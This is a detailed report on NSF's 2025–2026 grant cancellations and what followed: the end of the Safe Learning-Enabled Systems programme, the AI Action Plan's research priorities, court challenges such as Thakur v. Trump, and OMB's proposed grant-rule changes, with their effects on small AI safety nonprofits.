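No one appears to have reported that NSF cancelled any of these awards, but this is only weak evidence that the administration chose to spare them. NSF makes about 12,900 awards a year, so if a typical award lasts three years, roughly 39,000 were running in 2025. The 1,752 on the May list were about 4.5% of them. Had NSF picked grants at random, the chance of missing all 11 projects would have been about 60%. The true chance was probably higher, since NSF was searching for words about diversity and misinformation. But an award at a university that the government singled out could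 also have stopped without attracting attention. Confirming that all the awards survived would require checking each award number against the termination records.

The programme itself ended, in the sense that NSF stopped asking for proposals. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the original call, had only two deadlines, on 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024, and is now archived. The second deadline passed a year before Trump returned to office, and HigherGov's entry gives an archive date of 15 February 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. NSF could have announced a third round under Biden that year but did not. The Trump administration did not cancel the programme, though it has not revived it.

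The distinction may be little comfort to a safety researcher who won money in 2023. If the first awards run for three years, they end in about 2026, and there is no successor programme with the same name to apply to. The researcher must compete in general computing programmes against researchers working on other topics.

The private money is also less separate from politics than it looks. Giving through NSF let Open Philanthropy use the agency's expert reviewers and its reach among university researchers. But once NSF awards a donor's money as a federal grant, the grant is most likely subject to NSF's usual terms, including the clause on agency priorities. A donor that wants its grantees to be independent of the government would do better to fund them directly.

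### What the administration wanted from AI research

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had set out safety duties for agencies and developers. Three days later, he signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the goal and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan to achieve it. The change did not remove the basis for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, because it had opened eight months before Biden signed his order.

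The replacement order contained no commitment to safety researchers, and people in the field had reason to expect the worst. It was therefore somewhat surprising that the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, included a section on investing in AI interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. Control researchers look for ways to keep a system within its limits, and robustness researchers look for ways to keep it working when someone is trying to make it fail. Many AI safety nonprofits would describe their own work in these terms.

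The White House's reasoning was mainly about national security. It argued that the military cannot safely rely on advanced models where lives are at stake, because even their developers do not fully understand how the models reach their outputs. The plan recommended a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, together with NSF and the renamed US AI Safety Institute. It also recommended making these subjects a priority in the government's next AI research strategy.

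In the same document, the White House called for removing references to misinformation and diversity from the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The document favoured problems of reliability and security over most questions about social harm, much as NSF's cancellations had three months earlier.

The plan could tell agencies what the president wanted, but only Congress could provide new money. It also did not protect existing grants. The UCLA suspensions, which included 65 computing grants, came about a week after the White House published it.

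### Did the money arrive?

Some signs of support came before the plan. When NSF's director resigned in April 2025, the computing directorate assured researchers in its newsletter that AI would remain a key priority. The president's budget request for 2026 then proposed cutting NSF by more than half while keeping funding for AI and quantum research at current levels, as reported in WBHM's *Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation*. This would have raised AI's share of NSF's spending but would not have paid for any additional safety research.

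The shift towards AI is easiest to follow in school education. In August 2025 NSF issued a $30 million call for research on teaching science and technology in schools, focused mainly on AI. It also archived four older programmes, according to Education Week (2025). One of these, on learning in places such as museums and libraries, had most recently received $34 million a year alone. It was also among the programmes that had lost the most grants in April, by Thimons' count. AI education therefore gained a larger share of a smaller budget, a few months after NSF had cancelled Metaxa's grant on the subject. Nonprofits could apply, but researchers who had lost grants had to submit new proposals.

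NSF is offering a larger sum for AI datasets. It expects to spend between $60 million and $100 million on 25 to 50 awards of up to $5 million each, if funds are available. The call is not intended to help safety researchers, though better data might help some of them.

Cybersecurity funding followed a similar pattern of cutting and rebuilding. Nextgov/FCW found that the grants cancelled in April 2025 included some connected with CyberCorps, a scholarship scheme for future government security staff. In fiscal year 2026, NSF made its first awards under CyberAICorps, apparently the successor, which trains students to use AI in security and to build AI systems that resist attack. Building such systems overlaps with robustness research, but the awards are for colleges and universities to train people.

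Direct support for safety-related research has continued on a much smaller scale:

- NSF's *EAGER* record, named after its scheme for early-stage ideas, shows $250,000 for the National Academy of Sciences to draw up a research agenda on securing AI. The award ran from September 2025 to August 2026.
- OpenGrants reproduces the record of a $650,000 award to the University of California, Irvine, for interpretable neural networks in safety-critical systems. The funding code on the record suggests that the money came from the 2026 budget.
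- CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled machines, lists several projects that started in August 2025 on verifying or safely controlling such systems. They are due to run until July 2028.

The third group is close to what Safe Learning-Enabled Systems used to fund, so researchers in that area still have a source of grants. Researchers who study whether a language model might deceive its users have fewer options. The award to the National Academy of Sciences, a private nonprofit, is the closest thing here to a gain for an independent organisation, but the academy advises the government on all of science and is not an AI safety nonprofit.

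These awards are not enough to determine AI's share of NSF's 2026 spending, or whether total AI funding has risen or fallen from $800 million in 2023. New awards across the sciences had slowed sharply by May 2026, according to Ross, so AI could be taking a larger share of NSF's grants without receiving more money. None of the announced sums above is for the DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness that the White House recommended, and DARPA's spending would not appear in NSF's awards anyway. A safety nonprofit would be unwise to count on money from that programme in its budget before there is a call for proposals with a deadline and an amount.

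## Could researchers get cancelled grants back through the courts?

Most could not, but researchers at the University of California (UC) had NSF grants back within a month of suing in June 2025, and in November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal. Five academic associations and a union that sued NSF the same month, over cancellations across the country, had won nothing by September 2026. The two groups made different legal claims, and the claim determines which court can hear a case and whether that court can restore a grant or only award money.

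### Broken contract or unlawful decision?

Nobody can sue the US government unless Congress has allowed it. Two laws allow it in most grant cases. *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states), explains both clearly.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a person can ask a federal district court to overturn an agency's decision, for example because the agency had no good reason for it. The court can order the agency to reverse the decision but cannot award damages. Under the Tucker Act, claims based on a contract with the government go to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court that can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restore a grant. The Tucker Act also bars an APA suit if the claim is really about a contract, even if the grantee's complaint doesn't use the word "contract".

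If NSF cancelled a nonprofit's grant with $525,000 unspent, a district court could make NSF resume payments within weeks, while the case continued. The Court of Federal Claims could only award money at the end of the case, by which time the staff would probably have found other jobs.

In *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation* (2025), the associations argued the researchers' side before Judge Jia Cobb of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. They said they wanted their grants back, with all the conditions attached, rather than damages, which a grantee can spend on anything. They also argued that their grants were not contracts, because a contract requires each side to give the other something of value and NSF gets no direct benefit from the research it supports. Federal law draws a similar line between procurement contracts and grants.

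Judge Cobb was not persuaded, because the researchers had no right to the money apart from their grant agreements. She reasoned that their complaint was therefore about a broken agreement. An order to restore the grants would force the government to carry out the agreements, which is a typical remedy for breach of contract. She also found that NSF does get something of value, because grantees must publish their results and give the government a free licence to use any intellectual property.

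Other judges in the same court disagreed that summer about whether grants were contracts. One found that certain Agriculture Department grants were not contracts because they gave the government no direct benefit. Another found that certain Justice Department grants were contracts because the recipients had agreed to follow a long set of requirements.

The Supreme Court largely settled the matter on 21 August 2025, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*. A district judge had struck down NIH's cancellation of research grants and the internal guidance that led to it. The justices put the ruling on the cancellations on hold, because the Administrative Procedure Act probably did not let a district court enforce a duty to pay money under a grant. They left the ruling on the guidance in force. A researcher could therefore persuade a district court to strike down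 an agency's guidance and still not get the grant back.

This was a temporary order, which the justices issued while the appeal continued, and not a full ruling. Lower courts have followed it anyway. The Ninth Circuit considered itself bound by it, and Judge Cobb relied on it three weeks after it came out. Since then, courts have mostly sorted claims over cancelled grants like this:

| What the grantee argues | Where the claim goes | What the grantee can win |
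|---|---|---|
| The agency broke the grant agreement | Court of Federal Claims | Money |
| The agency had no good reason to end this grant | Most likely the Court of Federal Claims | Money, if the agency broke the agreement |
| The agency's new policy is unlawful | District court | An order striking down the policy |
| The agency ended the grant to punish a viewpoint | District court | An order restoring the grant |

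### The University of California researchers

Neeta Thakur, a doctor at UC San Francisco, was studying how wildfire smoke affected emergency room patients. In April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancelled her $1.3 million grant with $700,000 left to spend, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Berkeley law professors take on a case for colleagues* (2025). On 4 June she and five other researchers filed a class action against EPA, NSF and the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) on behalf of everyone in the same position. The university did not join the suit.

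On 23 June Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She ordered the three agencies to restore the grants of two overlapping groups of UC researchers. The first group had received form letters with no explanation specific to the grant. The second had lost grants because of the president's orders against DEI.

NSF sent its reinstatement letters by 30 June and restored the money each award had left on the day of termination, minus any closing payment. It kept the original end dates, so a team that had lost two months had to apply for an extension, which came without extra money. NSF also had to tell universities what to do if the lead researcher had already left.

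The government appealed. On 21 August the Ninth Circuit refused to pause the injunction, but a few hours later the Supreme Court issued its NIH order, and the appeals court had to reconsider. In May 2026 it ruled against the form-letter group, because a complaint that an agency gave no proper reason for ending a grant is the kind of claim the justices had sent to the Court of Federal Claims. It ruled for the DEI group, because those researchers relied on the First Amendment right to free speech, which does not come from a grant agreement.

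The government had argued that it was simply ending funding for programmes it no longer thought were in the public interest. The three judges accepted that it may choose which programmes to fund. But the agencies had left the programmes open and picked out individual grants to cancel because of the views they seemed to express. The judges relied on a 1998 case about arts funding, in which the Supreme Court let officials consider general standards of decency but warned them against using grants to penalise disfavoured views.

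The Justice Department also argued that the researchers were still free to look for private money, as CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) reported, but that argument also failed. The researchers had told the court that they had no other funding readily available.

Some of the cancelled projects had no connection with DEI. The researchers' lawyers cited a study of how leaf diversity affects aquatic insects. The lack of a connection probably does not defeat a First Amendment claim, because the Ninth Circuit considered the view that the agency believed a grant expressed. An ecologist whom NSF mistook for a DEI advocate could still argue that NSF meant to punish DEI advocacy.

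In August 2026 the government asked the Supreme Court to step in. Its lawyers warned that the ruling would "hamstring every future administration", according to Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants*. That seems overstated, because under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning a new administration can still close a programme, rewrite its next call for proposals or decline to renew a grant. But it can't cancel existing grants in an open programme because it dislikes the viewpoints involved.

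The justices turned the appeal down on 16 November without comment or recorded dissent. This leaves the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place, but it does not mean that the Supreme Court agrees with it. Courts outside the circuit do not have to follow the ruling, though Claudia Polsky, one of the researchers' lawyers, told CalMatters that she expects them to find it "quite persuasive".

Reported sums for the case vary. Mint gave $59 million for the NSF and NEH grants that the ruling protects, while the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court turns down Trump’s plan to cut off UC research grants* (2026) gave about $150 million for grants from the same two agencies. One figure may be for unspent balances and the other for the grants' full values. CalMatters counted more than $900 million in UC grants, across all agencies, that the government ended between January and July 2025, and reported that researchers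 had recovered almost all of them.

The researchers don't yet have a final judgment. They asked Judge Lin for one in July 2026, after the agencies admitted how they had chosen the grants, but she put most of that request on hold until the Supreme Court ruled. NSF and four other agencies promised not to cancel the disputed grants again while the Supreme Court proceedings were pending, according to *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), a case history by Farella Braun + Martel, one of the researchers' law firms. The appeals court had already removed the injunction for researchers who were only in the form-letter group, and they have presumably now lost the protection of that promise too.

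In September 2025 Judge Lin also ordered NIH and the defence and transport departments to restore UC grants. EPA agreed to a settlement that would permanently restore $19 million, and a judge was due to consider it in December 2026, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Supreme Court declines Trump bid to revive DEI research funding cuts*. The Energy Department's grantees have waited longest. Judge Lin refused them an injunction in January 2026 because there was not enough evidence that the department had treated them unequally. Six months later, the department admitted that it had selected grants by how their states voted.

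### The associations that sued NSF

The American Educational Research Association and five other plaintiffs sued NSF on 18 June 2025, two weeks after the Thakur suit. They asked Judge Cobb to reinstate every grant from the mass cancellation. Three of the six had lost NSF grants themselves, including the Women in Engineering ProActive Network, the professional body for a small field, and the American Association of Colleges and Universities, which had lost four.

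She refused on 10 September. She thought the claims about past cancellations probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, for the reasons above. She could hear the associations' challenge to NSF's new priorities as applied to future applications, but they had not shown that waiting for a full trial would do them irreparable harm. She could also hear their constitutional claims, which concerned Congress's control of spending, the fairness of the termination process and the vagueness of the termination rule, but she thought them unlikely to succeed. The associations had not argued that NSF was punishing a viewpoint, the argument that kept the California injunction in place.

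NSF told grantees in form letters that staff had "carefully and individually reviewed" each award. It later admitted in the California case that this was untrue, at least for UC grants. If the associations had been able to use that admission in 2025, it might have strengthened their claim that the decisions were arbitrary. It would not have solved their main problem, because they were in the wrong court to get the money.

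Their case is still pending. In March 2026 Judge Cobb let the claims about NSF's change in priorities proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026). NSF handed over the official record of its decisions in June, almost a year after the associations sued. Both sides then asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. In early September the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*, a public record of the case, still listed no relief for the plaintiffs.

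If the associations win, NSF may have to stop using its April 2025 priorities to reject new proposals. That would help researchers who are applying now, but probably not those who closed their laboratories in 2025.

### Nonprofit grantees in New York

Nonprofits had more success against NEH, which cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million in April 2025. The grants averaged roughly $70,000, which is closer to what a young nonprofit might hold than a typical NSF grant is. The American Council of Learned Societies, a nonprofit federation of scholarly associations, was among the organisations that sued. McMahon (2026) ruled for the grantees in May 2026 in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

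Judge McMahon sits in a district court, so she must have found that at least some of the claims did not depend on a contract. Her ruling came nine months after the Supreme Court's NIH order, so a grantee outside California could still win in a district court. She also ruled on the merits, while the California researchers still have only a temporary order.

NEH was unusually easy to beat in court. Its written policy for choosing which grants to cancel started with those that promoted environmental justice, DEI or "gender ideology", and Mint cites a New York Times report that DOGE staff used ChatGPT to pick out grants. An agency that kept fewer records of its motives would be harder to beat.

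States have won protection against future grant cancellations based on changes in the government's priorities. A group of 21 attorneys general and three governors asked a judge for this protection, but did not try to recover grants the government had already cancelled. In July 2026 Judge Indira Talwani agreed with them and adopted the narrow reading of the termination clause, which ties it to the goals an agency had when it made the award, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump officials can’t revoke grants due to new agency goals, judge rules*. The plaintiffs feared losing $5.4 billion in grants. Private nonprofits were not part of the case, but their lawyers could cite the judge's reasoning.

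### How far the California injunction protected researchers

NSF tested the limits of Judge Lin's order within weeks by suspending 280 grants at UCLA at the end of July 2025. The grants were worth $179 million in total, and Shan found that $90 million of that was unspent. One $25 million grant, for a mathematics institute, had only $5 million left. The suspensions also hurt other institutions, since 83 of the grants were for projects they shared with UCLA.

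The suspension notices accused the university of tolerating antisemitism and using illegal racial preferences in admissions, but made no accusation against the researchers. NSF argued that it had complied with the injunction because the order covered terminations, not suspensions. Judge Lin rejected this on 12 August, writing that a suspension with no end date was "functionally identical to a termination from the researcher's perspective", according to Higher Ed Dive's *Judge orders NSF to restore cut funding to UCLA*. NSF said the next day that it had reinstated the money.

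The interruption lasted about two weeks but did some permanent harm. One UCLA professor told the court that a graduate student who might have joined the team had gone to another project.

The UCLA victory may be hard to repeat. NSF's complaint was about the university and had little to do with the researchers' views, and Judge Lin's order seems to have covered the suspensions because NSF gave no reasons specific to each grant. The Ninth Circuit threw out the half of the injunction based on that reasoning in May 2026. UCLA is also protected by an injunction in a related lawsuit, which CalMatters' *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions* (2026) mentions. A researcher at a university without such a lawsuit would need another argument.

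In April 2026, NSF suspended 18 grants at UC Berkeley, together worth nearly $21 million. This time it gave a reason for each grant, citing undisclosed foreign funding. But Berkeleyside, a local news site that obtained the letter, found the wording largely boilerplate. Most of the countries NSF named were US allies, such as the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and only one of the 18 entries mentioned China. The suspended work included AI research on autonomous driving.

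Markita Landry, a chemist about two-thirds of the way through a $600,000 grant on editing plant genes, told Berkeleyside she knew of no tie to the United Kingdom, the country NSF had named. In its letter, NSF called the university's conduct "misconduct" in some places and refused to let it correct the problem. NSF would not explain its evidence.

Two of the 18 were grants that NSF cancelled in 2025 and restored under Judge Lin's order. One of them, worth $1.4 million, paid for museum exhibits that Indigenous young people helped design. Jedda Foreman, a leader of the project, is one of the six researchers who brought the class action. Polsky suspected the suspension was "a different way to cancel the grant", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration again suspends UC Berkeley research grants*.

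She may be right, but the injunction only covered grants that the agencies ended by form letter or because of the DEI orders. To use it against an allegation about foreign funding, the researchers would have to show that the allegation was a pretext. They could point to the timing and to the two restored grants. NSF could answer that 16 of the 18 grants had never been reinstated through the lawsuit, and that universities have a duty to disclose other funding. In late May 2026 Berkeley's researchers were still gathering documents with the university's lawyers, hoping NSF would reverse its decision.

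Berkeleyside also reported that UC researchers who had recovered their grants were rewording new applications to avoid sensitive topics and hiring more slowly in case the money stopped again. Labs may therefore hesitate to hire someone for three years even after an injunction restores their funding.

### How many NSF grants came back

NSF reinstated 114 awards at 45 institutions because of the June 2025 injunction. UC has ten campuses, so most of those institutions must have been outside UC, probably as partners on projects that a UC researcher helped lead. The UCLA order in August brought back up to 280 more grants, for a total of about 394.

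The Grant Witness database listed 417 NSF grants as possibly reinstated at the end of that month. If it included both groups and they did not overlap much, this lawsuit produced more than 90% of the reinstatements, leaving about 23 grants for all other routes, including settlements between universities and the government.

The 114 awards are the better measure of how much of the spring cancellations the courts reversed, because the UCLA grants had been frozen for only two weeks. They equal about one-fifteenth of the 1,752 grants on NSF's May list. No court has ordered NSF to restore the rest. In October 2026, professors at California State University, a separate system from UC, sued over their own cancelled NSF grants, and the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the UC case should help them.

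### What a small nonprofit could do

Suppose the nonprofit with $525,000 unspent has eight staff, two months' reserves and no connection to the University of California. It could appeal to NSF, but one plaintiff in the Washington case tried that and NSF refused, according to the court record.

A nonprofit that holds an NSF grant directly could sue in the Court of Federal Claims. To win, it would have to show that NSF broke the agreement, and NSF would point to the grant's clause on agency priorities. Judge Talwani's narrower reading of that clause would help the nonprofit, but the claims court would not have to adopt it. The size of any award is also uncertain. NSF grants reimburse costs, so a nonprofit that laid off its staff to survive might have few unpaid costs to claim.

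A First Amendment claim in a district court would offer more, because the judge could restore the grant at the start of the case. But an AI safety nonprofit would find it hard to prove that the agency objected to a viewpoint. The Ninth Circuit treated DEI as a viewpoint because the term conveys the belief that excluding disadvantaged groups is wrong. Interpretability is a research topic, which the government has much more freedom to stop funding. The nonprofit would have a stronger case if an agency had searched for phrases like "existential risk" and cancelled the grants of people who seemed to want AI companies to slow down, while still funding other work in the same programme.

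Nonprofits with subawards are in the worst position. Normally, only a party to a contract with the government can bring a contract claim in the Court of Federal Claims, and a subrecipient's agreement is with the university. Judge Cobb acknowledged that some researchers might have no court to hear such claims, but held that she could not fill that gap. In the Ninth Circuit's case, Judge Morgan Christen wrote separately that a claim about a grant is still a contract claim even when the person bringing it never signed the agreement. A subrecipient could still bring a constitutional claim or ask the university to sue, though a university that depends on NSF for other grants might not want to.

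Court fees are small compared with the cost of lawyers' time. The associations paid $405 to file their case, plus $100 for each lawyer who needed special permission to appear. At an assumed $500 an hour, 300 hours of legal work would cost $150,000, more than a quarter of the money the nonprofit was trying to recover. The UC researchers avoided this cost because Farella Braun + Martel worked without charge and Berkeley law professors helped to lead the case. Democracy Forward and a private firm represented the associations. The associations have asked the court to make NSF pay their legal fees, but they would have to win first.

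A nonprofit that cannot find free lawyers would do better to join a larger case. An association can sue on behalf of its members, as several did in Washington, and split the legal costs among them. The nonprofit would lose some control over the arguments, and the association's choice of claims can matter more than the strength of its members' complaints, as it did in the Washington case.

Court relief can also come too late. The NEH grantees waited 13 months from cancellation to judgment, and by September 2026 the associations had waited 15 months without any relief. The UC researchers won their injunction 19 days after suing, but they sued in June over grants that the agencies had ended in April. NSF sent its first cancellation letters on 18 April 2025 and finished sending reinstatement letters on 30 June, 73 days later. A nonprofit with two months' reserves would have run out of money by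 then.

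## How have US grant rules and spending changed since the cancellations?

The government-wide grant rules had not changed by early December 2026, because Congress had temporarily blocked the Trump administration's plan to make grants easier to cancel. Congress had also rejected a proposal to cut NSF's budget by more than half. Yet NSF made far fewer new awards than usual in the first eight months of fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to May 2026).

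### The order of August 2025

President Trump signed an order on 7 August 2025, while the first lawsuits over the cancellations were under way, that requires senior appointees to review new grant awards. "Every tax dollar the Government spends should improve American lives or advance American interests," he wrote in *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Trump, 2025). Under the order, a political appointee at NSF can stop an award that the outside experts, the programme officer and the division director all support.

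The order also directed agencies to revise the terms of existing grants "to permit immediate termination for convenience, or clarify that such termination is permitted" (Holland & Knight, 2025). The law firm Crowell & Moring took this as an admission that most existing agreements did not allow such terminations. The first half of the instruction supports that reading, but the government can still point to the words "or clarify" to argue that it always had the power. This matters less at NSF, whose standard terms already contained the priorities clause it used in 2025.

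An executive order directs agencies but does not by itself change an agreement that a grantee has already accepted. NSF can, however, change the terms of older grants when it adds money to them, as it did with its 2024 general conditions. If NSF introduced a convenience clause this way, a nonprofit on a continuing grant would have to accept the clause to receive its next $300,000 instalment. A nonprofit on a standard grant gets no later instalments, so it would probably keep its old terms until the grant ended.

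Trump also directed OMB to stop grantees from drawing money without an agency's express authorisation. A small nonprofit that pays salaries monthly and then claims them back could run short of cash if an official is slow to approve a payment, even with its grant still in force.

### What OMB and NSF proposed

On 29 May 2026 OMB and 41 other agencies proposed to rewrite the Uniform Guidance, the government-wide grant rules that include the termination clause. The proposal would require agencies to align their programme goals with the administration's policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Senior appointees would review awards before agencies issued them. Where applicable, discretionary awards would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".

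Some AI safety nonprofits could pass that test more easily than others. A team working on interpretability could cite the White House's AI Action Plan, which recommends such research, but a team whose findings support stricter regulation of AI companies would find it harder to show that it advanced the president's priorities, even if expert reviewers rated its proposal highly.

OMB also wants to turn the guidance into binding regulation. After this one joint rulemaking, any change OMB made through the usual public process would apply across the government without each agency having to adopt it. The new termination provisions would override an agency's own regulations unless a statute required the agency's version.

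In June NSF proposed to align its grant policies with OMB's rule, including the termination provisions. Its draft would also stop grantees from charging publication costs to their awards, according to *The Week of June 29, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics. NSF also warns in the draft that organisations may not recover all their indirect costs, such as rent and accounting, if an award has too little money left. A university can often cover these costs from other income, but a nonprofit with one or two grants may have to ask a private donor to pay them.

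The termination wording would change as follows:

| | Current rules | OMB's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| When the agency may end an award | When it "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities" | When the agency decides that ending it is in the agency's interest, including when it "does not effectuate program goals, Federal agency priorities, or the national interest" |
| Whether the award must contain the clause | The agency can use this ground only if the award's terms include it | Agencies must put it in their grant agreements, unless an exception applies |
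| When the agency may suspend an award | NSF's manual treats suspension as a step for recipients with a fault to correct | Also when the agency decides that a suspension is in its interest |

The agency's interest would become the general test, and a poor fit with its priorities would be only one way to meet it. OMB would also drop the words "no longer", which gave some support to the narrow reading of the clause. Both versions apply only as far as the law permits.

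### One cancellation under both rules

Suppose the nonprofit with a $900,000 NSF grant studies why language models deceive their users. After 15 months, new NSF leaders decide that AI money should go to making American industry more productive, and they end the grant. The nonprofit loses $525,000 under either rule, and the termination letter might look much the same, but the rule affects what the nonprofit could argue afterwards.

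Under the current wording, the nonprofit could argue that NSF broke the agreement because the research still serves the goals NSF had when it made the award. It could cite Judge Talwani's ruling to support that reading of the agreement.

Under OMB's wording, that argument would mostly disappear, because the nonprofit would have agreed in writing that NSF could end the grant to spend the money on something else, even if the research was going as planned. The nonprofit could still argue that Congress had required NSF to fund such work, or that NSF was punishing a viewpoint, but it would need evidence for either claim.

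The proposal would therefore most weaken contract claims, which most grantees who want their money back have had to rely on since the Supreme Court's order in the NIH case.

NSF could also suspend the grant without accusing the nonprofit of anything, and this could harm a small team as much. If the nonprofit held a subaward, the university would have the same powers as a federal agency and could end the work in its own interest.

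### The arguments over the rule

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) lists OMB's three objectives: better transparency, accountability and oversight; a clear legal status for the rules; and less burden on recipients. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Understanding the OMB's Proposed Rule on Guidance for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) quotes OMB's aim of improving oversight "over the use of taxpayer dollars". There is a reasonable case for part of this. Voters elect a president partly to set priorities, and a three-year grant can commit money well into the next president's term. Companies that sell to the government have also accepted, for decades, clauses that let it end a contract for its own convenience.

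Companies with government contracts are better protected against losses from cancellation than nonprofits with NSF grants. A contractor can usually claim a settlement and can also set a price that allows for the risk of cancellation. An NSF grant only reimburses costs, so a nonprofit cannot use it to build a reserve.

The 2025 cancellations also weaken the accountability argument, because NSF cancelled grants without assessing them one by one. Under OMB's wording, the agency would only have to decide that a termination was in its interest, which is easier to do in bulk than showing that each award had stopped serving its purpose.

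The proposal drew almost half a million comments, and opponents threatened to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). On 1 July, Senate Democrats asked OMB to withdraw it. They argued that OMB lacks the legal authority for the changes, and that letting agencies end awards so freely would undermine Congress's control of spending. The first argument may be the greater legal risk to OMB. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026), nobody had previously read the relevant laws as letting OMB write regulations that bind grant recipients, which is why the rules have been called guidance.

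Nonprofits objected mainly to the uncertainty. The head of Safe Horizon, a New York charity that runs domestic violence shelters, wrote in Common Dreams' *How New Federal Grant-Making Rules Will Endanger Survivors* that agencies could cancel grants "at any time for any reason". That slightly overstates the rule, because the Constitution and the statutes behind each programme would still apply. But the rule would feel much like that to a small organisation that can't afford a lawyer.

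### Neither proposal is final

OMB meant to finish its rule by 1 October 2026. In August the Senate added a ban on finalising it to a stopgap funding bill, which keeps agencies running at the previous year's levels until Congress passes full budgets. The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Given those margins, many Republicans must have voted for it, but they were also voting to keep the government open before the midterm elections, so we can't tell from the count how many of them disliked the rule.

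Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) explains that the ban lasts through 11 December 2026 and also covers any "substantially similar rule". The ban does not cancel Trump's 2025 order, so agencies can presumably keep adding convenience clauses to new awards. It is unclear whether the ban covers NSF's draft, which would change NSF's own grant policies and not the Uniform Guidance. NSF took comments on the draft until 24 August, but it would have little reason to finish before OMB, since the draft exists to match OMB's rule.

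On 4 November, OMB announced sessions with Native American tribes about the proposal and said it would consider their views before taking final action (Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026)).

The ban will lapse unless Congress renews it. OMB has asked for another stopgap, lasting until 31 March 2027 (Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026)). *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, an online campaign aimed at researchers, warns that none of the proposed funding bills would block the rule. Democrats won control of both chambers in November's elections, and Rosa DeLauro, who is likely to lead the House Appropriations Committee, insists that any final budget deal must block it. But the Democrats don't take over until January, so OMB could have a few weeks to finalise the rule. Even then, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature (Akin's *The Midterms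 Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026)).

### The budget that Congress passed

Trump requested $3.9 billion for NSF for fiscal year 2026, a cut of 57%. Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee's Democrats. That was $310 million, or 3%, less than in 2025 and 124% more than Trump requested (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, 2026).

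NSF's main research account got $7.18 billion, which the committee calls level with 2025. COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) shows a 14% cut to the same account, but its 2025 figures for NSF's accounts add up to more than NSF's total budget that year, so the committee is probably right. Most of the loss was in STEM education, which Congress cut by 20% to $938 million.

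In the statement accompanying the bill, Congress also directed NSF not to cut any directorate's research money by more than 5% compared with 2024. COSSA, which represents social scientists, welcomed this as a sign that Congress wanted NSF to keep supporting every field. The committee expected the budget to pay for nearly 10,000 new competitive awards.

### The fall in new awards

By mid-June, with about three and a half months of the fiscal year left, NSF had spent only 20% of its budget, according to Grant Witness (2026). It had made 30% as many awards as it normally had by that date in the years before Trump returned to office. *Science* reported a lower figure from Grant Witness, one-eighth of the 2025 total, but that most likely compares part of one year with all of 2025, so the 30% figure is the fairer measure of the slowdown.

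NSF could still have spent most of its budget before 30 September by quickly making large awards, but that would not have restored the usual number of grants.

Some of the delay had ordinary causes. A 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 stopped grantmaking, and the White House released NSF's budget late, according to *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, *Nature*, 2026). NSF made no awards from 4 to 12 June. It had made similar pauses in January and April 2025, unconnected to a shutdown, a budget crisis or the start of a new fiscal year. Grant Witness found that the last pause of that kind before 2025 was in 1970.

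In an NSF memo of 18 June, the head of a unit in the mathematics and physical sciences directorate told programme managers that the unit had only just learned its budget for the year, five months after Congress approved the money. The budget was roughly $78 million, or 30%, below the previous year's level of about $260 million. According to *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* (Mervis, 2026), programme managers are cautious about recommending proposals before they know what they can spend. The late budgets would therefore have delayed decisions even in programmes whose money was safe.

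When the budgets arrived, they were smaller than staff had expected. NSF was cutting hundreds of basic science programmes by 20% to 30% or more, and the biology directorate lost $200 million. The memo told programme managers to "pull back any award recommendations in the queue" and not to tell researchers, according to van Deelen (2026) in the magazine *Eos*. An applicant in that unit with excellent reviews and a recommendation for funding could have lost the award in June without being told.

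### Where the missing money may have gone

NSF has not explained the cuts. Unnamed people inside and outside the agency told Mervis that they suspected NSF was making room for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative it had announced in May. Perhaps half a dozen teams would receive up to $300 million each over six years to turn NSF-funded discoveries into products and industries. Congress had not provided money for X-Labs in the 2026 budget. NSF was also rumoured to be holding back $1 billion or more of the $8.1 billion that Congress had approved for its research directorates.

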